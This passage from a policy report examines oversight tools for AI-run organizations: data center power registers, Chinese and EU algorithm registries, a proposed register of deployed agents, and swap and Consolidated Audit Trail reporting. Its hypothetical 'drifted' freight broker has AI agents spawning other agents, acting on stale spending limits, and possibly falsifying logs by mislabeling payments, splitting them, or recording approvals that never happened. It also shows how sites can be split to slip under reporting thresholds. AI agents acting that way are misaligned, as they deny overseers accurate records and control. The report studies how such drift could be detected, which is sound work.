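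A separate effort would create a federal register of large computing sites. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes binding reliability standards for the grid, but its list of registered companies did not include data centers. In *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) gave NERC until December 31 to propose standards for data centers and criteria for registering them. The need became more obvious six days later, when data centers in Northern Virginia dropped 3.8 gigawatts of demand at once. *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements* (Howland, 2026) reports that the grid operator PJM called this the largest such event in its history.

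NERC first proposed registering sites from 20 MW, then raised the threshold to 50 MW for sites supplied at 100 kilovolts or more. *NERC Computational Load Standards* (Brinckman, 2026) calculates that the 50 MW threshold would cover 86 percent of the data center demand expected by the end of 2027, compared with 80 percent at the Texas threshold. NERC sent its proposal to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). The register would list a site's owner and operator but not the tenants who use its servers.

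The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal energy statistics agency, is planning a survey that would include much smaller sites. In April 2026 it told Senator Elizabeth Warren that the survey would be mandatory and would follow voluntary trials in several regions that included questions about on-site generation. Researchers currently have to estimate national data center electricity use. The *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) did so by combining equipment shipments with models of how much power each device uses.

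On November 27 the EIA proposed an annual form for data centers with at least 1 MW of computing equipment. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that the EIA expects 1,400 filers to spend a combined 12,200 hours a year on it, or almost nine hours each. The notice does not specify whether answers will be mandatory. The EIA would publish only totals, and the law that protects the answers limits them to statistical use, so investigators could not search the forms for a site that a developer had left out of another report.

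Utilities may also soon have to report on computing sites. 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026) says that a bill Congress passed on December 1 directs the EIA to add these sites to Form 861, which utilities already file every year. The EIA could then compare the utilities' reports with the data centers' own.

### Low compliance in Europe

Since 2024, EU law has required data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use, water use and other details to a European database. In the first round, only about a third of the data centers thought to be covered reported, according to a technical study for the European Commission.

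Some operators may not have known about a new reporting duty, and compliance may improve. But officials can easily overlook a missing report if they have no complete list of data centers. Utilities could supply most of that list because they know which customers use as much power as a data center.

### How much power 100,000 chips need

A server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips draws up to about 14.3 kilowatts, including its processors, memory and fans. The site also needs power for cooling and loses some in its electrical equipment, so the calculation below adds 25 percent.

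| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Number of servers | 100,000 chips ÷ 8 | 12,500 |
| Power for the servers | 12,500 × 14.3 kilowatts | 178.75 MW |
| Power for the whole site | 178.75 MW × 1.25 | About 223 MW |

The site would need three times the Texas law's power threshold. Even 100,000 of the older H100 chips, roughly enough to meet Biden's cluster threshold, would need about 159 MW. The same method gives the number of B200s that would bring a site under each reporting rule.

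| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Threshold | B200 chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas Senate Bill 6 | In force | 75 MW for the site | About 33,600 |
| NERC registration | Awaiting FERC approval | 50 MW for the site | About 22,400 |
| EIA survey | Proposed | 1 MW of computing equipment | About 560 |
| EU energy reporting | In force | 500 kilowatts of computing equipment | About 280 |

Newer chips tend to draw more power, so fewer of them would reach each threshold. They also do more calculations per watt, so a fixed threshold in megawatts allows more computing every year.

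### Shell companies, turbines and smaller sites

Data center developers often hide their names from the public while they buy land and negotiate tax breaks. In 2018 the city of Midlothian, Texas, approved more than $10 million in tax breaks for a data center proposed by Sharka LLC. City officials would not say who was behind the company. The Washington Post later reported that Google was. Developers also ask local officials to sign confidentiality agreements. Eric Bonds, a sociologist at the University of Mary Washington, found such agreements in 25 of 31 Virginia localities with data centers or plans for them.

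Companies have ordinary commercial reasons for this secrecy. Landowners raise their prices when they learn that Google is buying, and competitors can learn where a company plans to expand. Even if a shell company files the request, the utility still knows the location and the amount of power. It is harder to connect the shell company to its owner and to other sites the owner controls.

On-site generators can keep much of a data center's demand out of the utility's records. When xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, opened a data center in Memphis in 2024, the grid could not yet supply all the power xAI wanted, so the company brought in gas turbines. The Southern Environmental Law Center counted 35 of them in aerial photographs, with a combined capacity of about 420 MW and no air permits. Memphis's mayor said only 15 were running, but thermal images taken in April 2025 showed heat coming from 33. That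 July the county health department issued a permit for 15 turbines.

A Texas data center that generated all its own power and never connected to the grid would not have to file a connection request under Senate Bill 6. Its owner would still need gas, turbines and usually an air permit, so other companies and agencies would have records of it. The Memphis case shows that outsiders can use a plane and a thermal camera to check an official account of a large gas-powered site.

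A less conspicuous method is to divide the chips among smaller sites. Five sites with 20,000 B200s each would need about 45 MW per site, which is below both the Texas and NERC thresholds. Even if the sites were larger, the developer would not have to disclose the connection between them, because the duty to disclose similar requests covers alternatives, where approval of one request would affect another, and this developer intends to build all five.

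The New Mexico Public Regulation Commission's *Large Load Policy Technical Analysis Survey* (2026) describes clauses that add up demand across a company and its affiliates, so that requests split among them are counted together. These clauses work only if the utility knows which companies are affiliates, and an organization could hide that by using five shell companies with different names.

A developer could spread a large number of AI agents across several sites more easily than a large training run. Agents working on separate tasks can run at separate sites with little loss, but the chips in a training run have to exchange data constantly, and long distances slow them down.

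### What a power meter can reveal about AI

Electricity use is probably the hardest trace of a large computing site to hide. Chips turn almost all the power they use into heat, and the equipment that releases it is visible from above. The utility also measures the site's power use with its own meter, so it doesn't have to rely on what the customer reports. Neither the cooling equipment nor the meter readings help much in detecting a site of 600 chips, because it uses about as much power as a small factory.

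Connection requests are weaker evidence than meter readings, which show that a site exists and is using power now. Most of the Texas requests may never become data centers, and an official looking for a secret computing project would have to find it among proposals totaling hundreds of gigawatts.

Neither record shows what the computing is for. NERC's definition of a computing site includes cryptocurrency mining, AI and ordinary business software. Hourly readings might help distinguish some uses, because thousands of chips training one model often speed up and slow down together. But a cloud data center may have thousands of tenants, and the meter measures their total power use. If AI agents started choosing a laboratory's experiments, its power use might not change.

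Meter readings would be more useful as a check on another report. At 40 percent of their maximum speed, 100,000 B200s could perform 10^26 operations in about 13 days. If a laboratory with that many chips reported two training runs of that size in a year, the runs would account for about 26 days of computing. If the meter showed the site running near full power all year, serving customers and running smaller experiments might explain the rest, but an official could ask for the records. The comparison would require readings for a named site, which the EIA's statistical survey would not provide.

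The freight broker leaves no such trace because it rents its computing. The 68 H100s that its budget could rent for a year would need about 110 kilowatts, including cooling, which is 0.05 percent of the power for the 100,000-chip site. In the drifted version, three cloud providers pay for that power as part of the electricity bills that cover all their customers. Their utilities would have no reason to know that the broker exists.

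## Registries of algorithms and AI systems in China and the European Union

Electricity use can reveal a large computing site but not what its software is for. Rules in China and the European Union require disclosure about the software itself. Chinese companies have filed algorithms with the national internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), since 2022. The EU's AI Act requires makers of certain risky AI systems to list them in a central database, but the European Commission has not opened it yet.

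### China's filing system

China built its system through three sets of rules.

| Rules on | In force since | Who has to file |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | March 1, 2022 | Services that rank, filter or push content, or that dispatch work |
| Synthetic content | January 10, 2023 | Services that generate or alter text, images, audio or video, and companies that supply them with the technology |
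| Generative AI | August 15, 2023 | Services that offer generative AI to the public in China |

In all three, the duty to file applies only to services with "public opinion properties or social mobilization capabilities", meaning roughly that they could spread ideas widely or move people to act. Concern with content only partly explains the rules. According to Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, face-swap apps and investigative journalism played a large part in shaping them. The 2022 rules also respond to complaints that dispatch software pushed delivery drivers into dangerous work.

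A filing goes through four steps:

1. The company identifies itself and names a person responsible for the algorithm's security.
2. It describes the algorithm and the product that uses it, and uploads an assessment of its own security.
3. The regulator checks the filing. For AI tools, the local CAC office forwards it to the central CAC for final approval, according to Briefly's *Thousands of Companies Are Driving China's AI Boom*.
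4. The CAC publishes an entry with a filing number, which the company must display on its website or app. The company has ten working days to report changes.

The 2022 rules let a company file up to ten working days after launching a service. According to Briefly, AI tools have to go through the process before launch.

Public entries in China's algorithm registry contain little information. *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* (Sheehan and Du, 2022) examined the first thirty, which usually ran to a single page. The social media company Weibo explained, as any user of the site could have guessed, that its list of popular searches adds up measures of search, discussion and sharing, then multiplies the total by a coefficient for interaction.

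Sheehan and Du learned what the CAC receives by reading the registry's user manual, which includes screenshots of the forms. Companies must name every data set they used to train the algorithm, give its source, and say whether the algorithm takes in biometric or other personal information. The public cannot see the security assessment. The CAC does not appear to receive the code, and it may lack the staff to understand everything it does receive. Sheehan and Du cite a report that employees of ByteDance, which owns TikTok, had to use metaphors and simplified language when they met CAC officials.

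Even so, they think the registry was a sensible place to start. Before it existed, officials did not know which influential algorithms were in use or what to ask about them. Officials can now learn which company to contact, even from an entry with few details.

### The security review for generative AI

A company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public must also pass a security assessment, which is far more demanding than the algorithm filing. It must show how its product avoids 31 categories of risk, including discrimination, psychological harm and "violating core socialist values". A 2024 technical standard describes how to test for these risks. Among other requirements, a company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and its model must refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions it should not answer.

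ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* describes a dispute among scholars about whether China's registration requirement amounts to a license. Angela Huyue Zhang wrote that many AI companies now only have to register their assessments with a local CAC office, while Sheehan found that regulators had begun to treat registration more like licensing. Sheehan's description fits developers of large public chatbots better, since they need the CAC's approval before they launch. Companies that build a product on a model the CAC has already approved can usually complete a simpler local registration.

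The CAC had approved 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024 and 346 by the end of March 2025. The algorithm registry is much larger and covers thousands of companies.

The fines are small. Under the 2022 rules, a company that gets its filing by giving false information can lose the filing and be fined 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (at most about $14,000). Being taken offline is a much heavier penalty. In the first stage of a 2025 campaign against the misuse of AI, the CAC said it had acted against more than 3,500 AI products, including apps and agents. That total includes unregistered services but also products that broke other rules, such as apps that create fake nude images, so it is not a count of companies that had failed to file.

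### Who registers in the EU

The EU's database covers AI systems intended for sensitive uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, policing, migration, and justice and elections. The AI Act lists the specific uses within each area and calls these systems high-risk. The provider is the company that develops a system and sells it, or puts it to use under its own name. The deployer is an organization that uses the system.

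*Article 49* of the Act sets out who has to register, and the European Commission's *Annex VIII* lists the fields.

| Who registers | Main content of the entry |
|---|---|
| Provider of a high-risk system | Name and contact details; the system's purpose, inputs and basic logic; countries where it is available; instructions for use |
| Provider that has judged its own system not to be high-risk | Name and contact details; the system's purpose; the legal ground for the exemption |
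| Public body that uses a high-risk system | Name and contact details; a link to the provider's entry; summaries of its assessments of the effects on fundamental rights and privacy |

Private companies that only use a system do not register. A bank could use a listed system to score every loan applicant in Portugal, and the database would name only the company that made the system. In *Welcome to the High-Risk AI Systems Database*, on the test version of the database, the European Commission promises "a comprehensive view of AI systems deployed across the EU", but that is accurate for public bodies at best.

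Most entries will be public and machine-readable, under the European Commission's *Article 71*. Systems for policing, migration and border control go into a restricted section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can open. Those entries leave out the system's inputs and logic, and public bodies do not have to summarize their assessments. Systems that help run critical infrastructure, such as power and water supplies, go into national registers instead.

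A provider that fails to register a high-risk system risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies.

### How a provider exempts its own system

A system intended for one of the listed uses can still escape the high-risk rules. The European Commission's *Article 6* lets its provider conclude that it poses no significant risk because it does one of four things:

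- performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting applications by grade level
- improves work that a human has already finished
- detects patterns in past human decisions, without replacing them unless a human properly reviews the result
- prepares material for a later assessment

The provider cannot use this route if the system profiles people, for example by predicting how reliable they are. A provider that does use it must document its reasoning and show it to the authorities on request, but nobody has to approve that reasoning. The exemptions for foreign agents have the same weakness.

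The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would make it harder for providers to exempt a system from high-risk classification. Requiring a human to take part would not be enough on its own. If several AI agents together influence a decision about someone, authorities would judge them as one system, so a company could not exempt a hiring tool by splitting it into five harmless-looking parts.

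In 2025 the Commission also proposed ending registration for exempted systems. Industry largely welcomed the idea, while civil society groups and some legislators saw a loophole, according to IAPP's *A view from Brussels*. Without an entry, authorities would have had trouble learning that a provider had exempted itself. Parliament and the member states kept the duty to register but simplified the form, as *Digital omnibus on AI* (2026) explains. Providers must still name the condition they rely on for the exemption, but they no longer summarize their reasons or list the countries where they sell the system. For police and migration systems, even the restricted entry omits the condition.

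### The dates after the 2026 amendments

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made these changes in July 2026, also postponed most of the high-risk rules, but not the article on registration.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| August 2, 2026 | The duty to register formally begins |
| Second half of 2027 | The Commission expects to open the database |
| December 2, 2027 | The rules that define and govern high-risk systems in the eight areas begin to apply |
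| August 2, 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities to comply |

Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including business registration requirement for Annex III high-risk AI systems* records the August 2026 date as formally in force. Henning (2026), in *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards*, reported that the database was delayed and that companies might still have to register in the meantime. Until the database opens, they have nowhere to register. A provider could also argue that it has nothing to register until December 2027, because the article that defines a high-risk system does not apply before then. An authority would find it hard to fine anyone for failing to register during this period.

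High-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt unless their design later changes significantly or they are intended for public authorities. A company that bought a hiring tool in 2026 could therefore keep giving it more authority without the tool ever appearing in the database, as long as its design did not change significantly.

### How earlier public registers fared

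Several governments have already tried to list the algorithms their own agencies use. This should be easier than registering private companies' algorithms, because a government can give its agencies orders and does not need them to reveal trade secrets.

| Register | Duty | Result |
|---|---|---|
| UK algorithmic transparency records | Mandatory for central government departments since February 2024 | 33 records published by January 2025 |
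| Dutch algorithm register | No general legal duty | 5 percent of the AI systems that auditors found in central government |
| US federal AI inventories | Mandatory for most agencies since a 2020 executive order | 20 of 23 agencies reviewed had filed for 2022, and 15 of those inventories had gaps or errors |

The British figure comes from Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, which criticized the slow progress. The figure is hard to interpret on its own because nobody had a full list of the tools departments should have recorded.

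The Dutch figure is the most useful of the three because the Netherlands Court of Audit made its own list first. In 2024 it asked 70 government organizations what AI they were using or trying out and counted 433 systems. Some were only experiments, which an agency might reasonably leave out of a public register, but they hardly explain a gap of 95 percent. The agencies had not assessed the risks of more than half the systems.

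In the United States, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) checked federal agencies' AI inventories and found about 1,200 current and planned uses. Agencies have since improved their inventories, which listed more than 1,700 uses in 2024. The inventories leave out intelligence agencies and most military uses.

Agencies faced no serious penalty for leaving something out of any of these registers. The EU's fines may produce better results from companies, but the Dutch audit suggests that an authority will first need its own list of systems, as with Europe's data centers.

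### Content control and product safety

China's rules are based on what a service might lead the public to read or do. The CAC therefore focuses mostly on services with large audiences, and it can use its security review to block a chatbot before anyone uses it. Sheehan and Du note that companies make separate filings for the government and the public, and that the government alone decides what counts as a risk.

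The EU treats an AI system more like a regulated product, such as a lift or a medical device. The provider decides what the system is for, tests it against the rules and declares that it complies. In most of the eight high-risk areas, no official has to approve it first. The public gets more information than in China, including the instructions for use. A rejected job applicant could in principle look up the tool that ranked her.

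China's design gives officials more power to demand changes, but a regulator that can keep a chatbot offline because of its political answers can also do so for any other reason. The European design carries less of that risk but relies more on providers being honest. Both are limited in detecting drift because they describe a product at the time its maker offers it, and an organization can later lose human direction while using the product exactly as described.

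### The freight broker in both registers

If the freight broker operated in China, it would probably file nothing. The generative AI rules exempt companies that use the technology internally without offering it to the public. A website chatbot built on an approved model would need the local registration, which would describe the chatbot but not the agents that sign contracts. A large freight platform whose software assigns loads to thousands of drivers might have to file its dispatch algorithm.

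If the broker opened an office in Rotterdam, whether its software counted as high-risk under the EU's AI Act would depend on how its agents choose truckers. The Act's list of high-risk uses does not include pricing freight or paying suppliers, but it can include assigning work to people. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, software that gives loads to the nearest driver would generally not be high-risk, but software that favors drivers who are punctual or accept more jobs would be. The high-risk category includes software that assigns work this way to self-employed drivers in a position similar to employees, but not software that rates only trucking companies.

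If the broker bought the ranking software, the supplier would register it. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* confirms that a private deployer does not have to register the software it uses, so the broker's name would not appear in the registry.

If its agents wrote the software, the broker would be the provider and would have to register before using it. The database would then list the director as the person with legal authority to represent the company. In the well-supervised version, she would know about the tool and could explain it. In the drifted version, the agents might file an accurate entry in her name or never realize that they had built something the Act covers. An inspector could ask her whether she had ever overseen the tool as its instructions for use describe, but nothing in the entry would give the inspector a reason to ask.

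### A register of deployed agents

Proposals to register AI agents came before the agents existed. In 1996 the lawyer Curtis Karnow proposed a "Turing Registry", which would certify intelligent software, charge its developers a premium based on the risk, and pay for damage the software caused. In 2017 the European Parliament called for an EU register of advanced robots. Gillian Hadfield, a law and economics scholar, has more recently argued that governments should register autonomous agents and give them legal identities, much as they do for companies. The agent identifiers that Chan and colleagues proposed could provide the technical part of such a registry.

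Researchers have also begun to make their own lists. The *AI Agent Index*, which Stephen Casper and colleagues published in 2025, described 67 agent systems and found that few of their developers had published results of outside safety tests. Like the EU database, it lists products, so a reader could learn what a purchasing agent was built to do, but not that a freight broker had given one access to its bank account.

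A register organized by deployer would fill that gap. Each organization would list the kinds of agents it runs, what each may sign or spend without approval, and which human can shut it down. It would have to update its entry whenever those powers grew. The well-supervised freight broker's entry would hardly change from year to year, while the entry for the broker that drifted would show two increases in the payment limit and then a group of agents unrelated to freight. Each update would be true, and together they would record the drift, which does not appear in that broker's tax returns or ownership filings.

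The register should list kinds of agents and their powers, since running copies start and stop too quickly to register. A spending threshold, applied to the combined budgets of all a company's agents, would exempt a bakery that lets an agent reorder flour from registration.

Getting companies to file and keep their entries current is the harder problem, since the drifted freight broker's director might sign updates without reading them. Her bank could check the entries by comparing the registered limit with the payments it processes. If an agent with a $5,000 limit tried to send $40,000 to a new contractor, the bank could hold the payment and call her. But the bank can do this only if it knows which payments an agent made, and the broker's agents use the company's ordinary login.

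## Continuous machine-readable reporting of trades

A company whose AI agents sign contracts every few minutes can change a great deal between updates to a register of those agents. Financial regulators had the same problem with trades, which happen too often to report on periodic forms. After the 2008 financial crisis, US rules began to require a machine-readable record of every swap and of every order to trade listed shares or options. Swap data repositories hold the swap records, and the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) holds the order records. Both systems took more than ten years to work as planned.

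### What firms report about swaps

When Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, no regulator could work out who owed what to whom under swaps, because dealers negotiated them privately and kept their own records. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required firms to report every swap to a repository, a database that a private company runs under a regulator's supervision. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees most swaps, including those on interest rates and currencies. The SEC oversees swaps on a single company's shares, which dealers began reporting only after Archegos collapsed.

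Usually only one party to a swap reports it, so if a bank that deals in swaps signs one with an airline, the bank sends the record. The current rule, the CFTC's *Swap Data Recordkeeping and Reporting Requirements* (2020), divides reports into two kinds. Creation data cover the parties and terms, and firms must send them by the end of the next business day, or one business day later if neither party is a dealer or similar institution. Continuation data cover later changes, the swap's current value and any collateral, so a ten-year swap produces reports for ten years. Under a separate rule, repositories publish prices and sizes much sooner, without names.

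Three shared identifiers connect the records.

| Identifier | What it identifies | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Legal entity identifier (LEI) | Each party | 20 characters |
| Unique product identifier | The type of contract | 12 characters |
| Unique transaction identifier | The individual swap | Up to 52 characters |

An official can use a customer's legal entity identifier (LEI) to find all of its swaps, even if one dealer calls it "Acme Holdings" and another calls it "Acme Hldgs Ltd". Dealers have to renew their own LEIs every year. A financial firm that reports a swap must also get an LEI for a customer that lacks one or, if it can't, report the customer to the CFTC, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *CFTC Overhauls Swaps Reporting Rules* (2020).

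### Ten years of repairs

Dealers began reporting trades around the start of 2013. O'Malia (2013), then a CFTC commissioner, called the data "not usable in its current form" in his speech *CFTC’s Implementation of Dodd-Frank*. His staff could not use the files to find the "London Whale", a JPMorgan trader whose enormous swap positions had cost the bank more than $6 billion the year before.

The CFTC had specified which facts to report but not the format, so more than 70 dealers each used their own. The rules called for over a thousand fields per swap, many of which arrived blank, and the agency's programs crashed while loading the files. More than a year after reporting began, O'Malia said the CFTC still could not measure risk from the data, according to WatersTechnology's *CFTC Unable to Perform “Basic” Analysis of Swap Data*.

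The CFTC asked for comments on the rules in 2014, circulated draft specifications in 2015 and amended the rules for centrally cleared swaps in 2016. It rewrote the rules in 2020. According to Willkie's *CFTC Finalizes Swap Data Reporting Rules* (2020), the new version replaced hundreds of differing fields with a standard set of 128. It also required repositories to check each report against set rules and, according to the CFTC (2020), gave the agency its first data on the collateral behind uncleared swaps. The CFTC had proposed using Eastern Time for the date of a trade, but dropped the idea after firms explained that they would have to convert between three time zones.

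Firms had to follow the new rules from 2022, twelve years after Dodd-Frank. An automated check can catch a blank field or an impossible date, but not a plausible figure that is false. In 2023 the CFTC fined Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and Bank of America more than $50 million in total for swap reporting failures and other violations.

The rules are still changing. In June 2026 the SEC and CFTC jointly asked for comments on swap reporting, according to Newsfile's *SEC, CFTC Seek Public Input on Data Reporting Frameworks* (2026). The same month, US financial regulators abandoned a plan for a common identifier for financial instruments across their reports, as Natale and Malakian reported in *US regulators remove FIGI proposal from joint FDTA rules* (2026).

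### One order's path through the CAT

On May 6, 2010, US share prices fell by several percent within minutes and then mostly recovered. Gensler (2023), then chair of the SEC, recalled that regulators had no consolidated record of orders during this "flash crash". Exchanges kept separate records in different formats. Brokers answered regulators' requests through a system called electronic blue sheets, which covers only completed trades. Regulators' staff took almost five months to publish an explanation of the crash.

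The SEC proposed a consolidated record three weeks after the crash and adopted it in 2012 as Rule 613. Suppose a customer of Broker A orders 1,000 shares, and Broker A uses Broker B to reach an exchange.

| Time | Event | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00.000 | Broker A receives the order and numbers it A17 | Broker A |
| 10:00:00.020 | Broker A sends it to Broker B, which numbers it B902 | Both brokers |
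| 10:00:00.045 | Broker B sends it to the exchange, which numbers it X5540 | Broker B and the exchange |
| 10:00:00.046 | 600 shares trade | The exchange |
| 10:00:05.000 | The customer cancels the other 400 | Both brokers and the exchange |

The brokers must report by the next morning. The CAT's operator, a subsidiary of the brokers' regulator FINRA, then links A17 to B902 and B902 to X5540, and gives the chain a single number. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) calls this a "daisy chain". If Broker B never reports receiving A17, the operator cannot complete the chain and can ask why.

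The 400 canceled shares would not appear in blue sheets. Cancellations are essential evidence of spoofing, in which a trader places orders she intends to cancel so that others misread demand. The SEC says that regulators use the CAT to investigate spoofing and similar manipulation.

The SEC also credited the CAT in a 2022 case. A trader at an asset manager had tipped off an acquaintance about his employer's large orders, and the acquaintance traded ahead of them. Staff found the pattern in CAT data, and the SEC put the profits at $47 million. The trader later pleaded guilty to criminal charges. In a 2021 study of the surge in GameStop shares, SEC staff used CAT data to show that the number of accounts trading the stock each day rose from under 10,000 to almost 900,000 in a few weeks.

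### Late, large and expensive

The SEC approved the exchanges' plan for the CAT in November 2016. The exchanges replaced their first contractor in 2019 after it missed deadlines. Trading also grew far faster than anyone had planned for.

| | Plan or estimate in 2016 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| All brokers reporting | November 2019 | Full operation in July 2024 |
| Records per trading day | 58 billion | About 611 billion in 2024 |
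| Yearly running cost | $55.8 million | Budgets of $248 million for 2025 and $156 million for 2026 |

The daily figure for 2024 is the year's 154 trillion events divided by 252 trading days. Options account for much of the growth. According to the SEC, the median number of options quotes per day rose from 8.8 billion in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025. Jones Day (2025), which represented the trading firm Citadel Securities against the SEC, says the system cost more than $1 billion to develop.

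The way the exchanges ran the CAT probably made its costs harder to control. They approved its budget, and a 2023 SEC order let them pass their entire share of the bill to brokers, who had no vote. The American Securities Association, a trade group, and Citadel Securities challenged the order. On July 25, 2025, the Eleventh Circuit (2025) struck it down as arbitrary, noting that the original plan had expected exchanges and brokers to share the costs. The ruling left the CAT itself in place (Sidley's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC’s 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail*, 2025). The court delayed the effect of its decision for 60 days so that the SEC could redo its economic analysis (Katten's *A CAT-astrophic Funding Model*). Brokers kept paying in the meantime (CAT LLC's *CAT Alert 2025-03*, 2025).

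In March 2026 the SEC approved a two-year replacement funding model for the consolidated audit trail (CAT) that splits the cost of each trade equally between the exchange, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*. The American Securities Association went back to court within days. The SEC also cut costs by shortening the time the CAT keeps data and removing functions that regulators rarely used, according to XBRL International's *SEC pushes ahead with cost reductions to consolidated audit trail* (2026).

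### Privacy and the removal of names

The original plan would have stored investors' Social Security numbers, birth dates and account numbers alongside their trades. The SEC dropped those in 2020 and dropped US investors' names, addresses and birth years in February 2025. In January 2026 it made the changes permanent, extended them to foreign investors and companies, and let the exchanges delete the old data.

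The CAT still gives each customer a code, so staff can follow one person's trading across several brokers without knowing who she is. To learn her name, they have to ask a broker. This adds little delay when an investigation starts from a suspicious pattern, as with spoofing, but more when staff start from a person, such as an executive's brother, and have to find his accounts.

Critics object to collecting the data at all. In *CAT's Out of Cash*, NCLA, a civil liberties group, calls the CAT a mass surveillance program that Congress never approved. Its lawyers argue in *Davidson* that the program violates the Fourth Amendment and exceeds the SEC's authority. A Texas judge put the case on hold while the SEC reviewed the system. Removing names made stolen data much less dangerous, but it does not address the objection that the government records everyone's orders without suspecting anyone in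 particular.

On November 20, 2026, the SEC proposed to repeal Rule 613 and run the CAT itself, with money from Congress. Exchanges and brokers would report largely the same data directly to the SEC or an operator it chose (Randall, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*, 2026). *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (Legis1, 2026) reports that exchanges, brokers and FINRA had supported public funding, and that comments are open until January 25, 2027. Better Markets, a group that favors stricter financial regulation, wants the SEC to secure the money before it takes over (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Watchdog urges SEC to secure funding before taking control of trade-tracking system*, 2026). That is sensible, because a Congress that dislikes the CAT could otherwise end it by leaving it out of a budget.

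### What made the data usable

The early swap reports were often correct, but nobody could combine them. Shared identifiers and a fixed format solved most of this problem, and regulators could have required both before collecting any reports. Instead, the CFTC spent ten years fixing a system that firms had already built around their own formats.

Reports from both sides also make errors and omissions easier to detect. The CAT receives two accounts of every order that one firm sends to another, so it can detect when one is missing. US swap rules rely mainly on one party, and an error in its report may go unnoticed for years. The EU requires both parties to report a swap, and in 2020 its markets regulator found that repositories could not match about 47 percent of open contracts with a report from the other side. With one-sided reporting, the regulator would not have known about these discrepancies.

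Finally, someone has to be able to search the data. O'Malia's staff had thousands of swaps a day to search, and their software crashed. The CAT takes in hundreds of billions of records a day, but its users know what spoofing looks like and can write a search for it.

### An action feed for the freight broker

Neither system would reveal much about the freight broker. If its agents bought a swap to fix the interest rate on a loan, the bank would report both companies' LEIs and the terms, but not who decided to buy it. If they invested spare cash in shares, the CAT would record every order under a customer code. The CAT was once meant to hold the names of people authorized to trade for a company's account, but the January 2026 changes removed them too.

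A feed would need to include that missing name to reveal drift. The broker could send a record whenever an agent signed a contract, opened an account or made a payment. Here is the same $38,000 contract in both versions of the company.

| Field | Well-supervised | Drifted |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Sign a contract for traffic data, $38,000 | Sign a contract for data services, $38,000 |
| Acting system | Purchasing agent 4 | Agent 31, started by agent 4 |
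| Authorizing human | The director | The director |
| Type of approval | This contract | Standing limit of $50,000 |
| Date of approval | September 14, 2026 | January 8, 2025 |
| Time of action | September 14, 2026, 09:03:11 | September 14, 2026, 03:40:27 |
| Counterparty | LEI of a mapping company | LEI of a contractor new to the broker |
| Transaction number | Shared with the mapping company | Shared with the contractor |

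The director's name appears in both records, so the type and date of approval matter more than the name. A single record like the one on the right proves nothing, since every business has standing limits. But the director of the well-supervised company approves every new supplier herself. In the drifted company, an official could see the share of new suppliers that the director approved individually fall from 100 percent to almost none over eighteen months, while agents that do no freight work multiplied.

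### Cheap records and their authors

An AI-run company could produce this feed cheaply, because its agents already work through software that can log each step without manual entry. If the average load is worth $2,000, the broker handles 20,000 loads a year. With two contracts and two payments per load, it would send about 80,000 records a year. At that rate, 100,000 companies of the same size would send 8 billion records a year, little more than 1 percent of what the CAT receives on an average trading day.

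The more serious objection is that the agents might write the log. They could label the contractor "freight support", divide one payment into ten, or list the director as having approved something she saw only in a summary. They could do this without intending to deceive anyone. An agent that has learned to keep paperwork moving might fill in the director's name because records without an approver cause delays.

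Other systems should therefore write the fields that matter most. The company's bank can record the payment, and the director can approve contracts on a device the agents cannot use, so her name appears only when she has approved one. The contractor can report the same transaction number itself.

A regulator could also leave the full log with the company and collect only a daily hash, a short code calculated from the log that changes if the log is altered. If an official later asked for the log, she could recalculate the hash and see whether the company had rewritten anything. This would keep customers' names and prices out of a government database. But a hash does not help if the log was false when the agents wrote it, and the official would see the pattern only if she had a reason to ask for the log.

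The danger of a full feed is that nobody would read it. Drift has no known signature like the one for spoofing, and a falling approval rate could just as well mean that a director had learned which suppliers to trust. A regulator could start with the eight fields above and a few searches, test them on companies where inspectors had already examined the supervision, and add a field only when a search needed it. It would probably use AI to run the searches, and should choose a different model from those the companies use to avoid sharing their blind spots, as the agents in Anthropic's shop shared each other's.

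## Confidential reports or public disclosure

If the freight broker had to report what its agents did, the law would also have to settle who could read the reports. A customer might want to know whether a human approves the broker's contracts, but a thief might use the same information to find a company that pays invoices without asking anyone. Existing and proposed regimes handle access to reports in three ways.

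| Design | Regimes | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator only | US ownership reports, the BIS training and cluster reports, cloud customer files, the Consolidated Audit Trail | Almost nothing about a named filer |
| Public | Schedule 13D, FARA filings, the British company register, most of the EU's AI database | Most or all of the filing |
| Full confidential report with a public summary | State laws on AI laboratories, China's algorithm registry, swap repositories, Texas connection requests | Selected documents, a short entry or totals |

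California uses the third design when it makes laboratories publish their safety frameworks but keeps their summaries of internal use confidential.

### What filers want to keep secret

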